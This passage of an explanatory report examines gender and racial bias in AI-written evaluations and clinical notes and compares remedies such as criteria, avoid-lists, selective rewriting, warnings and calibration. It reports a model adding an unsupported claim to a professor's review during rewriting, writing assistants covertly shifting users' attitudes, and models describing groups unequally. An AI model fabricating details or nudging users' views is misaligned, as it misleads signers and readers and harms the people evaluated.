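where the bias is the average difference in predicted score between a male and a female version of the same application, and $\text{bias}_0$ is that difference when the training scores are fair. $\Delta$ is how much the program's estimate that the applicant is a man rises when the cues change from female to male. With a standard method of turning text into numbers, $\Delta$ was 0.91 and $\text{bias}_0$ was −0.64. At *b* = 2.5, the formula gives a male advantage of about 3.9 points, and the share of women among the top fifth of applicants fell almost to zero.

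The researchers then replaced the text with 396 criteria they developed with admissions staff, such as coursework and work experience. GPT-5 models scored every application on them. Programs trained on these criteria showed virtually no bias, even when the training scores strongly favored men. They also admitted the most women and the best applicants, as judged by the officers' original scores. A program given only relevant facts has little information about gender on which to base a bias.

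The criteria took a lot of work, including sitting in on committee discussions. They also don't prevent every bias. When Isley and colleagues simulated scores that unfairly rewarded economics, business and engineering degrees, the quality of the admitted class fell, because the degrees were among the criteria.

The wording rule would have a similar weakness, because women would get fewer confident sentences if managers recorded fewer achievements for them. The request for an example helps only if the manager answers it.

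The same phrase can convey different degrees of certainty depending on the rest of the sentence. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) points out that "probably pneumonia" conveys a different certainty from "probably pneumonia given patient history". Its method therefore compares whole sentences instead of giving "probably" a fixed value. An employer that adopts a wording rule should also check the finished sentences.

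### Giving the model a list of terms to avoid

Telling the model which words not to use takes far less work. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language* describes a test of this approach by the hospital group's researchers. They asked 14 models 60 clinical questions about alcohol and drug conditions, and physicians checked the answers against guidelines from two US health institutes. Terms to avoid included "addict" and "alcoholism".

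Stigmatizing language appeared in 35.4% of the answers produced without special instructions and 6.3% of those produced with them. The announcement calls the instructions "prompt engineering". *When AI Writes the Medical Record, Who Controls the Stigma?*, a Doximity opinion piece by the physician Lindsey Ulin, describes them as a list of biased terms to avoid.

The instructions cut the share of answers with stigmatizing language by 82%. The announcement gives the drop in likelihood as 88%, which is the fall in the odds. The effect is large, but it mostly shows that models can follow an instruction about vocabulary, because that is what the physicians were grading. The questions weren't clinical notes, and the announcement reports no comparison between groups of patients.

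The review *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* also reports that the models used labels such as "addict" particularly when the user's own text contained them, and that their behavior remained inconsistent. This reuse of labels matters for scribes and summarizers because their input is full of other people's wording.

A list can shrink a certainty gap even if the model still treats the groups differently. Suppose a scribe writes "claims" in 10% of notes about one group and 6% of notes about another, and a list removes 82% of those uses for both groups. The shares fall to 1.8% and 1.1%, so the gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 0.7. Notes about the first group are still 1.7 times as likely to contain the word, but far fewer patients are affected.

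A list can't stop a model from expressing the same disbelief in other words. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* gives the example of a patient who "became more intrusive and confrontational", where whether "confrontational" is stigmatizing depends on the context. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* describes a small model, trained on intensive-care notes, that sorted notes with 97.2% accuracy and found stigmatizing wording that existing guidelines don't list. A hospital could use such a model to flag sentences for the clinician, as Ulin suggests for harmful terms generally.

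Word lists also flag legitimate uses. Kennedy, writing about substance-use terms in medical records, names balancing appropriate and inappropriate uses as one of the challenges for clinicians. A doctor can nearly always replace "poor historian" with a description of what went wrong, but "probable" is much harder to handle because it belongs in many diagnoses.

### Rewriting selected sentences

After a draft is written, a program can find the problem sentences and ask a model to rewrite only those. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* tested this on agentic and communal language. Its benchmark has 5,400 prompts that explicitly state the person's race and gender: 2,400 for biographies, 2,400 for reference letters and 600 for reviews of professors. It tested three models, GPT-3.5 Turbo (a version of ChatGPT), Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are all now obsolete.

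A classifier labeled each sentence agentic or communal. The researchers trained it on 3,724 sentences that ChatGPT had paraphrased from biographies and two people had checked. It labeled 91.7% of similar sentences correctly, compared with 46.7% for matching words against a list.

Each group's figure is its percentage of agentic sentences minus its percentage of communal ones. The bias score is the variance of that figure across groups, so zero means no difference. If the figures for men and women differ by 9 percentage points, the score is about 40.

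All three models generally described men in more agentic terms than women. In reference letters, White people received the most agentic language and Black people the least. In reviews written by ChatGPT and Llama 3, Black women had the lowest scores of any group of professors. Average bias across all tasks was 34 for ChatGPT, 46 for Mistral and 57 for Llama 3.

The paper reports that bias was worst when gender and race were combined. Most of that increase is expected, because the spread across eight groups, such as Black women and Asian men, includes both the gender differences and the race differences. If the two added up, the combined bias scores would be about 41 for ChatGPT, 54 for Mistral and 68 for Llama 3. The actual scores were 44, 57 and 74, so Black women's low scores mostly reflect the sum of the separate race and gender differences, with little extra penalty for the combination.

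Another main finding is that the models were more biased than people. The researchers compared the models with human writing for biographies and professor reviews. They had no human reference letters and used AI-written letters from Wan and colleagues' 2023 study instead, so the comparison for letters is between two sets of AI drafts.

The researchers tested two remedies on a sample of 96 prompts per task. One added a fairness instruction to the prompt. The other used the classifier to find communal sentences and had the model make them more agentic. The table gives the overall bias score, with the lowest in each row in bold.

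| Model and task | Unchanged | Fairness instruction | Selective rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT biographies | 65.8 | **29.9** | 33.3 |
| ChatGPT reviews | 43.3 | 37.6 | **19.3** |
| ChatGPT letters | 32.7 | 39.1 | **19.6** |
| Mistral biographies | 42.4 | 33.7 | **26.1** |
| Mistral reviews | **32.0** | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| Mistral letters | 33.7 | 86.4 | **22.9** |
| Llama 3 biographies | **33.2** | 85.9 | 38.7 |
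| Llama 3 reviews | 60.2 | **9.5** | 73.3 |
| Llama 3 letters | 44.4 | 33.6 | **13.7** |

Rewriting did best in five of the nine tasks, including all three sets of letters, and cut the average score by about a fifth. The fairness instruction raised the average by about a tenth and made the results worse in four tasks.

These samples are too small to support firm conclusions. Before any remedy, the gender score for Mistral's reviews was 36.6 on the full set of prompts but 0.05 on the sample. If the choice of prompts alone can change a score that much, many of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The result for letters is more convincing because it holds for all three models.

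Rewriting can also make a draft less accurate. In the paper's own example, ChatGPT wrote that a professor named Carmen "goes out of her way" to make sure everyone keeps up. In the rewrite, she does so "by implementing effective teaching strategies", which the original never mentions. The paper presents this as a success, but a referee who signed the rewrite would be vouching for something the model made up. The rewrite also removes warmth as if it were a fault, which is odd in a review of a teacher.

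The same method could target hedges. A classifier would find sentences that hedge about a person's ability, and the model would be told to rewrite them from the notes without adding facts. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) gives some reason for optimism, since guided self-revision produced the most consistent gains among the methods it tested for reducing bias in models. But it didn't test for hedging in evaluations of people, and the model can only strengthen a sentence honestly if the notes support the stronger claim.

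### Warning the person who signs

The easiest safeguard to add is a notice that the draft may be biased, but the evidence from writing tools is discouraging. In the second experiment of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, researchers warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. The researcher Mor Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped," and PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that neither step reduced the shift in people's attitudes.

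Warnings did work in a different setting. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with a version of ChatGPT set up to change their minds. It was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favored the opposing party's sources. They knew which way it was supposed to lean and could resist the arguments they saw, but someone who accepts half a sentence from an autocomplete tool has no argument to resist.

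A general notice on a performance review is more like the first case than the second. A specific notice might work better, though nobody seems to have tested this. For example, it could highlight "might run a ward well" and prompt the manager to name the fact that supports it.

Another option is to let the person read the document. *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care* compared 876 notes on 97 patients, written before and after the patients could read them. On a three-point scale, ratings for language that allows only one point of view fell from 2.74 to 2.57, and ratings for language that admits other views rose from 1.13 to 1.34. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the change. Admitting other views could also mean writing "she reports" more often, so a count of evidentials might rise as the notes become more respectful.

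### Removing, equalizing or calibrating hedges

All these fixes need a target, and people who agree that unequal doubt is unfair can still disagree about what should replace it.

The bluntest fix is to delete every hedge. This eliminates the gap in hedging and requires no data about groups. It also loses less information in an AI draft than in a human one, because a model's "might" is often a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. But some hedges are accurate, as in "probable pneumonia", and a referee who has barely worked with someone ought to say so. Deleting hedges also leaves boosters and faint praise in place, so a model could still call Daniel "outstanding" and Maria "pleasant".

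An equal-counts standard would allow hedges but require the same rate for each group. An outsider could check this without judging anyone's merits. Unlike the other standards, it doesn't rely on the managers' notes. That is a serious advantage if managers write thinner notes about women, because equal counts would keep those notes from making the drafts about women more hedged.

Equalizing hedge rates makes evaluations less accurate when the evidence about the two groups really differs. In the invented audit, 24% of women's drafts and 11% of men's contained a hedge. To equalize the rates, the employer would have to delete hedges from 13 in every 100 women's drafts, add them to 13 in every 100 men's, or do some of both. If the gap arose only because the women had been in their jobs for less time, leaving less evidence about their work, deleting hedges would make their evaluations more certain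 than the evidence supports, and adding hedges would make the men's less certain than it supports.

Isley and colleagues found a similar drawback in admissions. One method they tested removes gender information from the data, which pushes the admitted class toward the applicants' gender mix. This method selected weaker classes than the 396 criteria did. They warn that forced parity can penalize the better-qualified group, in this case women, and may amount to illegal balancing.

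Equal wording for equal evidence requires only that two people with the same record be described with the same certainty, which is what most people would mean by treating Maria and Daniel fairly. An auditor can test for it with counterfactual pairs before anyone loses a job, and it allows hedging wherever the record is thin. Its weakness is that it takes the record as given, so if a manager never wrote down a woman's achievements, her evaluation will accurately reflect an unfair record.

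An incomplete record can also make the correction unfair. Isley and colleagues tried averaging each applicant's predicted scores as a man and as a woman, which removes any effect of swapping gender. This admitted substantially fewer women than the criteria did and produced a weaker class. The text data had missed some relevant strengths that were probably more common among women. The program had been using gender as a rough substitute for those strengths, so the remedy was to record them.

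Calibration judges wording by what happens later. If a radiologist writes "likely pneumonia", patients should turn out to have pneumonia about as often as "likely" implies. With *S* as the stated confidence and *Y* as the outcome (1 if the statement proves true and 0 if not), the usual measure of error is

$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S] - S\,\big|$$

which is zero for a perfectly calibrated writer.

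Comparing evaluations with later outcomes is the only standard that tests whether the doubt was justified. Suppose a hospital follows up nurses whose references said they "might run a ward well", and finds that 80% of the women and 60% of the men did. Counting hedging words would have made the references look fair, because they used the same word for both groups, but "might" understated how likely the women were to do well.

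Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, show how to correct such errors. People may use "high confidence" for anything from 80% to 100%, so the method treats each phrase as a range of probabilities and calculates which phrases a writer should swap. An overconfident radiologist might need to change "likely" to "maybe" 30% of the time.

But the method picks those 30% at random, so two patients with identical scans could get different words. It improves calibration overall but breaks the rule of equal wording for equal evidence. Calibrated wording can also be useless to a reader. If 70% of all nurses succeed as managers, a referee who writes that each one will "probably" succeed is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the hospital choose among them.

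The bigger problem is finding outcomes to check the model's certainty against. A later scan or test can often confirm pneumonia, but nobody learns how a nurse who was turned down for promotion would have done. If she is promoted, her success may be measured by a rating from the same manager who doubted her. If that rating is biased, calibration will train the model to repeat the bias.

The right standard therefore depends on the document. For a diagnosis, the standard should be calibration, checked for each group, because the truth usually becomes known. For references, reviews and credit memos, equal wording for equal evidence is the better rule, provided someone also checks whether the evidence was gathered equally. A difference in hedge counts between groups is best treated as a sign that something may be wrong. If the gap is 13 points, the employer should reread the managers' notes before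 anyone deletes hedges.
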